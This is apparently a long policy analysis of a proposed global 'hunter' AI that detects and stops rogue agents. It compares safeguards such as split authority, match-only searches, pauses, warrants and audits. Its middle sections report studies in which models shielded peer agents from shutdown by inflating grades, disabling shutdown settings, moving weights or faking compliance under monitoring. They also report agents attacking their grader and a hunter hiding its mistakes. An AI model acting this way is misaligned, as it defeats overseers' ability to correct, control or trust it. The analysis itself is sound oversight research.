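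A fast response also lets an adversary practise. It could plant evidence on its own machine and keep adjusting the evidence until the hunter stops the machine. If this takes 20 attempts, the adversary needs about 20 minutes when the hunter reacts within a minute, but nearly three weeks when each decision takes a day, and in that time a reviewer might notice the pattern.

TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* mentions a commercial kill switch from Trust3 AI that can fire automatically when an agent's security score falls below a set threshold. An attacker who learned what lowers the score might make the product switch off a useful agent. The direct damage would probably be confined to the company that installed it, but a global hunter with the same weakness would have authority to stop programs anywhere.

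Gruetzemacher limits automatic responses to accidents because an intelligent opponent would adapt to them. He also expects that a contained AI might use deception or persuasion to avoid removal. Treating accidents and intelligent opponents differently is sensible, but it requires knowing which one is behind an incident. An adversary that wanted to trigger the automatic response could disguise its attack as an accident. Gruetzemacher's framework largely leaves out detection and verification, the steps that planted evidence would corrupt.

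### The SolarWinds compromise

Whoever takes over a hunter gets its access. The SolarWinds breach is one of the best-documented cases of intruders getting in through a trusted administrative tool. SolarWinds, a US company, makes Orion, which helps organisations monitor and manage their networks and often holds credentials for their servers and equipment. Intruders had entered SolarWinds' systems by September 2019 and later hid a back door in Orion's updates. SolarWinds, unaware of the back door, signed the updates with its digital certificate, so customers' computers accepted them as genuine when the company began distributing them in March 2020.

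SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers installed an update containing the back door. In February 2021 the White House said the intruders had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service. FireEye, a security company that was also a victim, discovered the back door in December 2020, more than eight months after the updates first went out.

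The delay was partly because the back door's traffic resembled Orion's own. SolarWinds had also advised customers to exempt some Orion files from antivirus scans to prevent interference with the software. A hunter would need similar exemptions, or other security products might attack it. Anyone who stole the hunter would benefit from those exemptions too.

Orion's update system let the intruders turn one break-in into thousands of back doors, each valuable because Orion had access to the rest of the network. Vermeer's hunter would need the same reach. But the SolarWinds intruders still had to choose their victims and work through each network, which is probably one reason so few of the 18,000 suffered a serious intrusion. A stolen hunter could do that work for the thief, because it would be built to search unfamiliar machines and stop programs on them.

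US officials ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect or power down Orion, which left the agencies without a tool they used to watch their networks. If a thief took over a hunter, its operators might have to shut it down during the kind of outbreak they built it to stop.

FireEye, Microsoft and the web company GoDaddy took control of an internet domain that the back door contacted and used it to shut down copies of the back door. FireEye warned that this would not remove other ways in that the intruders had already installed. Vermeer sees a similar weakness in his digital vermin, because a rogue AI could discover their kill switch and use it against them. A rogue AI could do the same with a hunter's kill switch.

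Unlike Orion, a hunter would have to enter machines its opponent already controlled. A rogue agent that captured a copy could study its code or use any credentials it carried to enter other machines. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a malicious agent that looks for exposed AI models to hijack and recruits other agents to mine cryptocurrency. A hunter would presumably have better protection than those models, but it would also be a much more valuable target.

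### A hunter with the wrong aims

To defeat a rogue agent, a hunter would need much the same abilities. If its training had also given it unintended aims, it could pursue them using whole data centres and credentials that other defenders accepted. Its activity would look authorised, so it would not have to hide as a rogue agent does.

A hunter's unintended aim could be as ordinary as lowering the number of rogue agents that appear in its telemetry, if developers reward it for that. It could do so by stopping agents or by altering the telemetry, and its privileges might let it do either. According to IBTimes UK, Amodei says the July agents tried to break into the system that graded them. A hunter might similarly hide mistaken shutdowns that would lower its score.

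### Will models act against other models?

Experiments in 2026 tested whether AI models would report other models or shut them down. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) formed 420 teams, each with three agents built on the same model and a fourth member that posted a scripted message or stayed silent. Each of the three agents had a programming task with five automatic tests, one of which contradicted the instructions, so code that followed the instructions could not pass them all. In a third of the teams, the scripted member announced that it had cheated to pass its own faulty test. The researchers checked whether the other agents mentioned this cheating in their final reports to the user.

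Claude Opus 5.5 reported the cheating in 90 to 97 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 87 per cent, while the other five models reported it in 0 to 20 per cent. Telling agents that a human auditor would review the team chat made no reliable difference. GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the scripted message, so its low figure is not evidence that it would knowingly keep quiet. Nobody had asked the agents to report misconduct, and cheating on a coding test is much milder than attacking a company. A hunter explicitly told to report misconduct would probably do better.

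The confession also influenced some agents. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 98 per cent of cases when the scripted member admitted cheating, compared with 78 per cent when that member stayed silent. Some agents described cheating as "the team norm". The Claude models never cheated, whatever the scripted member posted. A rogue agent's messages could therefore sway a hunter that read them, depending on the hunter's model.

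A large hunter would probably consist of many agents working together. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as an organisation of up to nine agents, all with the same weights and a shared reward for the group's result. They tested versions from different stages of training in three scenarios based on the July attack. No agent took control from humans or joined a cyberattack, and at least 99 per cent of the agents playing engineers refused to sign a falsified safety report. But as training continued, the agents reported less to humans in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios. In the whistleblowing scenario, reporting fell, then recovered.

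Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but they did not test this. Their model was also much less capable than the best ones, though they note that none of the July agents alerted a human either. A group of hunters trained this way might refuse every harmful order and still not tell its operator when one member went wrong.

Models may be less willing to shut another model down than to report it. Yujin Potter and colleagues found earlier in 2026 that models sometimes resisted the shutdown of another agent, especially one they had a good working history with. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, repeated some of the tests on five models. In several tasks, some models inflated the grade they gave an agent's work when a low grade would lead to the agent's shutdown. In other tasks, models disabled the shutdown setting or moved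 the agent's weights to another server.

The replication ran about 50 trials for each combination of model, scenario and relationship. It confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios but not its size, and Gemini 3 Flash's results differed from the original figures by more than 20 percentage points. The four models tested with both AIs and humans did not protect an AI facing shutdown significantly more or less than a human employee facing dismissal, so loyalty among machines is not a good explanation. The agents facing shutdown were mostly poor performers or stored on a server due for retirement, so the results may not predict how a hunter would treat a dangerous agent. But they suggest that a rogue agent could gain leniency by first cooperating with the hunter, for instance by passing it useful tips.

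Training may change the form of this behaviour without removing it. In one small model, the combined rate of misbehaviour changed little over three stages of training, from 16.3 per cent to 17.5 and then 15.1. Moving another agent's weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 per cent, but pretending to comply under monitoring rose from 0.7 to 5.0 per cent. Developers who checked only for moved weights would have thought they had fixed most of the problem.

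### A hunter built on the same model as its quarry

None of these experiments tested a hunter against a rogue agent built on the same model. A hunter might favour such an agent. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) placed models in the role of researchers studying other models. Claude acted to protect its subjects in 56 per cent of cases, GPT in 36 per cent, Kimi in 20 per cent and Gemini almost never. Claude showed modestly more regard for a Claude subject than for models from other companies. A modest preference could affect a close decision, but it probably wouldn't stop a hunter from acting on clear evidence.

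Shared blind spots are a more serious concern. Of the seven models in the experiment by Ozer and colleagues, only the two that never cheated reported cheating most of the time. Seven models are too few to establish a cause, but a model that treats an action as normal is unlikely to flag it.

If one in ten model families has the flaw that made an agent go rogue, a hunter from a randomly chosen family has a 10 per cent chance of having it. A hunter from the agent's own family is very likely to have it, because the agent's behaviour shows that the flaw is there. This reasoning is weaker if the agent went rogue because of its instructions or a badly secured test environment.

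If the hunter and the rogue agent ran on the same model, the hunter's operators could study their own copy to predict where the rogue agent might hide, but the rogue agent could also study its copy to learn which disguises the hunter would miss.

Using a model from another company should reduce these shared faults but might not eliminate them. Fat Tail Daily suggests that the agents on Tencent's servers called themselves Claude because their developer had trained them on Claude's outputs, a shortcut known as distillation. If so, they might have learned some of Claude's faults too, and a hunter based on the Chinese model would be less independent than it seemed.

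### Would a narrow tool be safer?

Building a hunter without general abilities would largely address the worry about misalignment. Such a narrow tool might recognise known patterns and stop matching programs, but it would have no plans of its own and no interest in its own survival. Its narrowness would help much less against deception and theft. Somebody tricked Microsoft's antivirus software into removing good files in 2013, and intruders used Orion to enter government networks, though neither program had general agency. The damage was widespread because of the software's privileges, and a narrow global hunter would need similar ones.

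A narrow tool would also struggle against an opponent that keeps changing. If its operators need R hours to write, test and distribute a new rule, and the rogue agent changes its disguise every A hours, the tool has a working rule for at most 1 − R/A of the time, or never if R is longer than A. If each update takes a day, the tool would work at most about 86 per cent of the time against an agent that changes weekly, 50 per cent against one that changes every two days, and never against one that changes hourly. The July agents got round OpenAI's repairs in less than two days, so an update that took a day might have worked less than half the time. Skipping tests would make updates faster, but would risk another failure like CrowdStrike's.

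Vermeer expects even digital vermin to need the ability to modify themselves, although he classes them as tool AI too. If a tool rewrites itself on machines around the world, its developers cannot have tested every version that is running.

As a compromise, a general model could write the rules without any access to outside machines, and a narrow tool could apply them after an independent check. A misaligned model would then have to get a harmful rule past the check instead of acting directly. But the check would add to R, which brings back Vermeer's conflict between capability and control. The arrangement could work well against agents that take days to adapt, but it would be much weaker against the fast, resourceful opponent in Vermeer's scenario, which would best justify building a global hunter.

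## Could a hunter work with fewer powers?

A hunter could probably do much of its work with narrower powers, provided that the companies running the machines cooperate. Every limit reduces its speed or reach, some far more than others. Nobody has tried these limits on a global hunter, but most have been tried in other settings.

| Limit | Main risk it reduces | Main cost | Where people have tried it |
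|---|---|---|---|
| Separate the detector from whoever orders a shutdown | A deceived or faulty detector acts on its own conclusions | Time for a second decision | Small experiments, and search warrants |
| Leave searches and shutdowns to providers | One operator holds everyone's records | No reach where a provider refuses | Routine at cloud companies |
| Return only matches | Exposure of innocent people's records | Finds only details that somebody already knows | Checks for leaked passwords |
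| Take mild, reversible steps first | Lasting damage from mistakes | The agent may notice and react | Antivirus quarantine |
| Require several approvals | Misuse by one insider or government | Delay or deadlock | The internet's master naming key |
| Make powers expire | Emergency powers that become permanent | A gap if renewal comes late | US warrants |
| Allow outside audit | Hidden errors and overreach | More people see secrets | Website certificates |
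| Offer appeal and compensation | Innocent owners pay for mistakes | Money, and appeals from rogue agents | Vaccine injuries |

### Dividing the work

Barbieri and colleagues treat the language model in PocketAgents as an untrusted adviser. The model can read one telemetry store but cannot change it or run commands. It has a fixed number of queries, and each returns a limited number of records. When there are too many records to list, the model has to count and group them, so it sees fewer individual entries. The list of approved actions would limit the damage if an attacker planted a misleading log entry that led the model to request the wrong block.

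The researchers also want the software to reject any target that does not appear in the telemetry the model retrieved. Their prototype checks this only afterwards. The check would catch a model that invented an address, but it would not protect a hospital that somebody had framed, because the hospital's address would be in the telemetry.

For a hunter, the separation would have to cover credentials too. If the detector holds no credential that can stop a machine, and the body that orders shutdowns cannot search records, a thief has to compromise both to gain both powers. The body that orders shutdowns also needs its own evidence, or it will probably approve almost everything.

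Cloud providers could handle both surveillance and shutdown on their own machines. A hunter would send each provider a description of what to look for, and the provider would search its systems, decide whether to act, and carry out any shutdown. The hunter would not need to collect customers' records. The provider may also know something the hunter wouldn't, such as that the customer asked last week for help with a large transfer. But providers vary in speed and diligence. If each of 20 providers independently has a 95 per cent chance of responding within an hour, the chance that all 20 do is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. A provider may also be reluctant to search thoroughly, because shutting down a paying customer could lose it revenue.

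### Searching without seeing everything

Two companies can find out which suspicious details they have in common without showing each other the rest. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face could have compared hostnames as follows:

1. Each company converts every hostname on its list into a large number, h, using the same public method.
2. OpenAI raises its numbers to a secret power, a, and Hugging Face raises its own to a secret power, b. They do the arithmetic in a system where working backwards is impractical.
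3. They exchange the results, and each raises the other's numbers to its own secret power.
4. A hostname on both lists gives the same final number, h^(ab), whichever company went first. The other hostnames stay unreadable.

Google used a related method in 2019 to warn people about leaked passwords without learning the passwords. The calculation is fast enough for a hunter. If Hugging Face had circulated such a list on 13 July, OpenAI might have found the match up to a week earlier, although the attack had already ended.

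The method fails when an agent uses a new hostname and a new credential, because exact matching cannot detect suspicious behaviour. Participants can also abuse it. For example, a company or agency could check whether a journalist used a service by adding her email address to its list of "suspicious" details. An independent party would therefore have to approve the lists.

Apple's experience shows how hard it is to win trust for such a system. In August 2021 the company announced that it would compare photos being uploaded to its cloud service with a list of fingerprints of known child abuse images. Apple would learn about an account only after a certain number of matches. Within weeks, researchers had produced innocent pictures with matching fingerprints, and critics warned that governments could demand additions to the list. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

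### Slowing an agent down

To contain an outbreak, defenders can slow the copying instead of speeding up the hunter. Sending 500 gigabytes of model weights takes about 11 hours at 100 megabits per second and less than seven minutes at ten gigabits per second. If people need two hours to notice, check and stop the transfer, a rogue agent could send about 18 copies of itself in that time over the faster connection, but less than a fifth of one over the slower connection.

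In 2002 Matthew Williamson, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, proposed limiting how quickly a computer could contact machines it had not contacted recently. Worms need to contact many new machines a second, which ordinary programs rarely do. If a hunter slowed large transfers in a similar way, a mistake would make an innocent backup arrive late. An agent could divide its weights among 100 accounts and send each part slowly, so providers would need to recognise accounts working together. Slowing large transfers also does little against an agent that uses a small model, or sends only a short program and a stolen credential.

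If slowing the traffic isn't enough, a cloud provider can often pause a rented machine and save its memory and disk. The owner loses the service for a while but usually keeps the data, and investigators keep the evidence. Because a pause does less harm than deletion, weaker evidence can justify it. If a pause does a hundredth of the harm, the probability that the machine is running a rogue agent can be roughly a hundredth of what deletion would require, at least when a missed agent would be far more damaging than either step. Pausing a hospital system can still injure patients, so providers would need to know in advance which customers they must phone before a pause.

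### Who approves, and for how long

ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, has a master key for authenticating them and protects it with a procedure that requires at least three of seven appointed people to take part. The arrangement has worked well, but the participants schedule their meetings far in advance, whereas a hunter's approvers might get a call at night.

Suppose each of five approvers has an 80 per cent chance of answering within ten minutes. At least three will answer in that time in about 94 per cent of cases, but all five in only 33 per cent. Requiring three of five would therefore protect against one corrupt approver, usually without much delay. The rule could also let any one approver halt the hunter, though a corrupt approver could then do so to protect a rogue agent.

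An expiry date is more effective if the access ends automatically. A machine's owner could give a hunter a credential that works for 14 days, after which the owner would have to issue another. The hunter's operator would then need to justify continued access, rather than keeping it until somebody withdrew it. This safeguard works only on machines whose owners issued the credential. A hunter that broke into a machine could stay there after its legal authority expired.

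### Audit, appeal and compensation

Since 2013, public logs have let anyone check which companies have issued the digital certificates that identify websites. In 2015, Google discovered from these logs that Symantec had issued certificates for Google domains without permission. Google's browser later began rejecting new certificates that weren't in the logs.

A hunter could work similarly. It would publish a short digital fingerprint of each action immediately and give auditors the full record later, so that nobody could alter the record unnoticed. Providers would refuse any order without a log entry. This requirement would prevent the problem in the Section 702 audits, which missed searches that nobody had logged as searches, and would add perhaps a second to each shutdown.

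Auditors could also measure a hunter's precision, the share of its shutdowns that hit actual rogue agents, which no experiment has measured so far. By examining 100 randomly chosen shutdowns, they could easily distinguish a hunter with 1 per cent precision from one with 90 per cent. But they would need access to sensitive evidence, which would give adversaries another group of people to deceive or bribe.

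Owners can't make use of an appeal if they don't know why their machines stopped. Each shutdown would need a notice with a reason, a reference number and a staffed telephone number. Rogue agents could also appeal under invented names, so reviewers would need to check the owner's identity before restoring anything.

Since 1988, the United States has used a tax on each dose to compensate people injured by certain vaccines, without requiring proof of negligence. A hunter's operator could likewise pay a fixed sum for every wrongful shutdown. At $5,000 each, the 99,999 mistakes in the earlier example would cost about $500 million. Reducing the false-positive rate to 1 in 10,000 would save about $450 million, so the operator would have a strong reason to do it. But compensation does little for a patient who dies because a hospital system failed, and a state that runs a secret hunter may never admit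 causing the failure.

### Court-approved clean-ups in the United States

The FBI has already removed malicious software from private computers without asking the owners. A change to the criminal procedure rules lets one judge authorise such an operation across the country if the investigation concerns damaged computers in at least five judicial districts. The U.S. Department of Justice has cited the amended rules in its warrant applications.

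In early 2021, hackers broke into Microsoft Exchange email servers and left behind web shells, small programs that let them return. Many owners cleaned their servers after Microsoft published a report on 2 March, but hundreds of web shells remained in the United States at the end of the month. In an affidavit in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021), an FBI agent stated that most of the remaining victims were unlikely to remove the shells, because each had its own file name and location and some owners lacked the skill to find it.

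The warrant gave the FBI 14 days from about 9 April and listed the location of every web shell it could remove. FBI staff would open each shell with a password they already had, copy it as evidence, and send a command through it telling the server to delete only that file. They had tested the command on an FBI server and briefed an outside expert. The warrant did not allow them to copy anything else or change how the server worked.

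The FBI's operation removed web shells from hundreds of computers, according to *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server* (2021). It did not fix the flaw in Exchange or search for other malicious software, so hackers who had installed a second way in could have kept their access. The warrant let the FBI wait until 9 May to tell the owners, but the department announced the operation on 13 April. The FBI then emailed the owners or asked their internet providers to notify them. Some recipients may well have thought the email was a scam.

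The PlugX operation lasted much longer. A group of hackers paid by the Chinese government used PlugX, a type of malware, to steal files, and this version spread through USB devices. Infected computers regularly contacted one server for instructions, and French police had gained access to it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure Warrant*, the server requested the internet address of each computer that contacted it. If the address was in the United States, the server sent the malware's built-in self-delete command.

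A judge first approved this on 28 August 2024, and the last of nine 14-day warrants expired on 3 January 2025. By then the operation had removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States, according to the Justice Department's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware Used by China-Backed Hackers*. The FBI asked to delay notice until 11 January because publicity might have prompted the hackers to change the malware. An owner whose computer the FBI cleaned on the first day may therefore have waited more than four months to hear about it, and then only through an internet provider.

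These cases show that a defender can enter thousands of machines under strict limits. But much of their safety came from the FBI sending its commands through the malicious software itself. If the FBI had picked an innocent computer by mistake, there would have been no web shell or PlugX to run the command, and probably nothing would have happened. A hunter that stops an ordinary AI model because its behaviour looks suspicious would not have this protection.

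The judges also approved warrants with clearly defined targets. The Exchange warrant listed files. The PlugX warrant could not list the computers in advance, so it covered any computer that contacted a particular server and answered its commands, which any engineer could check. A warrant for an AI hunter might have to cover any machine where the hunter concludes that an agent is outside its operator's control, which would leave the most important judgement to the hunter.

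Court approval can be quick, since the FBI agent in the PlugX case could swear the affidavit by telephone. Investigation and testing take longer. The Exchange warrant began 38 days after Microsoft's report, partly because the authorities first gave owners a chance to act. An agent that copied itself every hour would have spread too widely to contain by then. The PlugX renewals also show that a short expiry date does not guarantee a short operation. But the expiry dates made the FBI return to court about every two weeks, and in its ninth application it reported how many addresses had received the command.

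### Japan's active cyber defence law

Japan has gone further by passing a general law for such operations, enacted as two linked acts in May 2025. Since 1 October 2026, police and the Self-Defence Forces have been able to enter hostile servers and disable them before an attack does damage, according to The Straits Times' *Pre-emptive cybersecurity laws enforced in Japan amid rising threats*. Operators of power plants, railways and other vital services must also report breaches.

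An independent commission, headed by former Sapporo High Court chief Hiroko Kondo, gives final permission for such an operation. Ministers may first discuss a case in the National Security Council. While the law was still a bill, the cybersecurity news site Dark Reading reported that officers could act without explicit approval when time was short. If Japan ever used the law against rogue agents, that exception could matter more than the approval requirement, because officers would have little time to stop almost any agent that can copy itself.

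The law's other main power lets the state examine communications data, but only some of it:

- **Which traffic:** messages that pass through Japan between foreign countries, or travel between Japan and another country. Messages within Japan are excluded.
- **What part of it:** an official outline, the Cabinet Secretariat's *重要電子計算機に対する不正な行為による被害の防止に関する法律案*, calls for automatic selection of "mechanical information". The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported the government's assurance that it would not analyse the contents of messages.
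- **On whose authority:** the state can reach agreements with operators of vital services. It can also take data without consent, with the commission's approval, if it would otherwise struggle to detect an attack or needs to examine traffic with particular foreign systems, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

Jiji Press' *取得情報の不正利用に罰則 無害化で事前承認* (2025) reported that in January 2025 the Japanese government was planning penalties for anyone who misused or leaked the data. The independent commission is also supposed to keep inspecting how officials handle the data. Continued inspection is a better safeguard than one approval at the start, but the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan’s New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture* expresses doubt about whether the commission will be independent and effective. It also notes that AI can increasingly identify people from data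 about their messages, even without the contents.

Japan's communications powers take effect on 23 November 2027, according to *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026) by the security company Recorded Future. On 9 November 2026, more than a year earlier, the government and ruling parties began serious discussions about extending them to communications within Japan. *Japan Mulling Expanding Cyberdefense Monitoring to Domestic Comms* (2026) reports that members of the ruling party argued that international traffic did not provide enough information to prevent attacks. After a series of data breaches, the prime minister had asked ministers to consider changing the law.

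The government originally had a statistic to support the narrower limit. In 2024, 99.4 per cent of the attack traffic that Japanese police observed came from foreign addresses, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について* (2025). But the figure counts packets of data, so a million crude scans outweigh one serious intrusion, and it can't show whether an attacker used a Japanese machine as a relay for the final step. The wish for domestic data is therefore understandable, and a hunter would create the same pressure towards wider coverage. Japan's proposal is not yet law, but it suggests that a limit may not last if it also restricts what the defender can find.

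Entering foreign servers raises another problem, because a Japanese commission can decide what Japanese police may do but cannot consent on behalf of the country where the server is located.

### Making a hunter less necessary

Some measures would reduce the number of rogue agents or make the remaining ones easier to find. They would be useful even if nobody built a hunter.

**Identities for lawful agents.** An agent could carry a digital certificate naming its operator, its permitted tasks and an expiry date, and sign its requests with a secret key. In 2025 OpenAI began signing the web requests of its ChatGPT agent so that websites could verify their source. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026) recommends records that let investigators trace an agent's actions and authority across systems. It also recommends making an agent's permissions depend on how it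 behaves, so that someone can withdraw them. The reasoning is sound, although Microsoft, which sells agent identities, funded the work.

Such identities could reduce false accusations. In the earlier example, the hunter marked 990 rogue workloads and 99,999 innocent ones. If 90 per cent of the innocent workloads carried valid identities and the hunter skipped them, only about 10,000 would remain marked, and precision would rise from 1 to 9 per cent. But a lawful agent that goes rogue keeps its certificate, at least until somebody notices, and other agents can steal one. If half the rogue workloads also had valid identities, the hunter would miss them, and precision would be under 5 per cent. Certificates are therefore more useful for tracing an agent to its operator than for declaring it harmless. They would also have to be cheap and easy to get, or small developers without them would come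 under suspicion.

**Customer checks.** In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. Such checks make it harder for an agent to rent a machine under an invented name. If Thickstun is right that capable models need large data centres, the strictest checks could apply only to customers who rent many powerful chips, which would spare students and small businesses. An agent could try to avoid those checks by renting a few chips from each of several companies. Customer checks also can't detect an agent that hijacks a genuine account, as OpenAI's agents did with a Modal customer's application.

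**Harder targets.** The July agents used published credentials and an application that required no login. Fixing such weaknesses also stops human criminals. Gruetzemacher proposes much stronger measures, such as hardware that lets autonomous systems act only with cryptographic authorisation and physical switches that let people shut down power facilities. He draws on work by Vermeer and his colleague Heitzenrater, who want to force even a very capable AI to rely on methods that may fail, such as persuading people. If an agent must persuade three people and has a 10 per cent chance with each, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, or more often if the same lie works on all three.

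This work is expensive and could take years, and hurried repairs can cause failures of their own, as the November outages showed. It also conflicts with using a hunter that breaks into machines, because such a hunter needs unrepaired flaws, which gives its operator a reason to keep them secret. In 2017 criminals and hostile states used a leaked Windows attack tool, widely attributed to the NSA, in outbreaks that crippled hospitals and companies. Hardening machines against all intruders would have prevented much of that damage, but it would also have kept a hunter out.

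A hunter might need fewer powers if developers stopped their own agents. A company's kill switch works quickly on models that the company hosts, and governments can order its use. Takenaka reports in *Japan Shifts to Proactive Cyberdefense* that in June 2026 the US government temporarily ordered Anthropic to suspend worldwide access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Taira Masaaki, who heads the Japanese ruling party's cybersecurity group, told Takenaka that access to a model stops immediately after such an order. Nobody has to enter a customer's machine, but suspending a model also cuts off its lawful users. Sparing them would require a switch that cuts off a single agent.

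### When the owner will not cooperate

None of these measures works against an agent that has already copied its weights to a machine whose owner won't help. The agent needs no certificate there, its developer has lost control of the model, and the provider may ignore customer checks and shutdown requests. A supporter of a powerful hunter can fairly argue that these measures work best on the agents that are easiest to stop.

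Outsiders can still isolate such a machine. In November 2008, two network companies disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company whose customers used its servers to control large botnets. Worldwide spam fell by roughly two-thirds almost at once, although nobody had entered the infected computers. Spam recovered over the following months as the criminals moved elsewhere. Isolating a rogue agent could cut off its money, its access to new machines and communication between its copies. This would work less well against an agent spread over thousands of home computers, or one in a country that protected it. Disconnecting a provider would also cut off its innocent customers.

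A limited hunter could be allowed to break into machines only in exceptional cases, with a named target, a court's approval and a short deadline. These restrictions would sometimes make it arrive too late. An unrestricted hunter might arrive sooner, but permission alone would not get it into a machine with no known flaw. Breaking into a hostile state's machine could also look like an attack by the hunter's government.

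### One suspicious account, two hunters

In a hypothetical case, a small company opened a cloud account three days ago. It rents eight powerful machines and pays with a prepaid card. At 2.10 a.m. the account starts sending 500 gigabytes of encrypted data to a new address at another provider. At one gigabit per second, the transfer will finish at about 3.17. The table shows how the two hunters might respond.

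| Time | Unrestricted hunter | Limited hunter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.12 | It searches the customer's bank, email and login records, then enters the machines and reads their disks | The provider's own detector flags the transfer. A match-only search of other companies' lists finds nothing |
| 2.13 | It concludes that it has found a rogue agent | The provider automatically slows the transfer to 100 megabits per second, so it would finish shortly before 1 p.m. |
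| 2.15 | It stops the machines, revokes their credentials and deletes the data at both providers | An employee reviews the alert and phones the company, using a number from a public register |
| 2.45 | It searches the records of everyone who has paid or contacted the account | Nobody has answered. An outside duty officer reviews the evidence and approves a 12-hour pause, with memory and disks saved |
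| 9.00 | The company's staff find that their machines are empty | The staff find a notice with the reason, a reference number and a telephone number |

The employee doesn't use the number on the account because a rogue agent could have supplied it and might answer convincingly.

If the company is a start-up moving its model to a cheaper provider, the unrestricted hunter may have destroyed months of work, and the staff may not know whom to ask about it. With the limited hunter, they show the provider their contract with the new company, get their machines back by about ten, and claim compensation for roughly seven lost hours.

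If the account does belong to a rogue agent, the unrestricted hunter stops it after it has sent about 37 gigabytes, and the limited hunter after about 46, still less than a tenth of the model. The extra 9 gigabytes or so hardly help the agent copy the weights, but the extra half-hour gives it more time to send stolen passwords or plant a small program elsewhere. The provider would have to warn the destination company and search for what had escaped.

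Suppose there are 100 such accounts and, as in the earlier example, about one is rogue. The unrestricted hunter wipes the machines of 99 innocent companies. If 20 of them would have answered the phone at that hour, the limited hunter pauses the other 79 until morning. The pause would do substantial harm and make some of those companies furious, but nearly all of them would recover.

The result changes if both providers refuse to cooperate. The limited hunter couldn't slow the transfer or pause the machines, and a judge would have about an hour to approve an entry before the copy was complete. The unrestricted hunter could still stop the agent at 2.15, provided it had a way into the machine and was right about what it had found.
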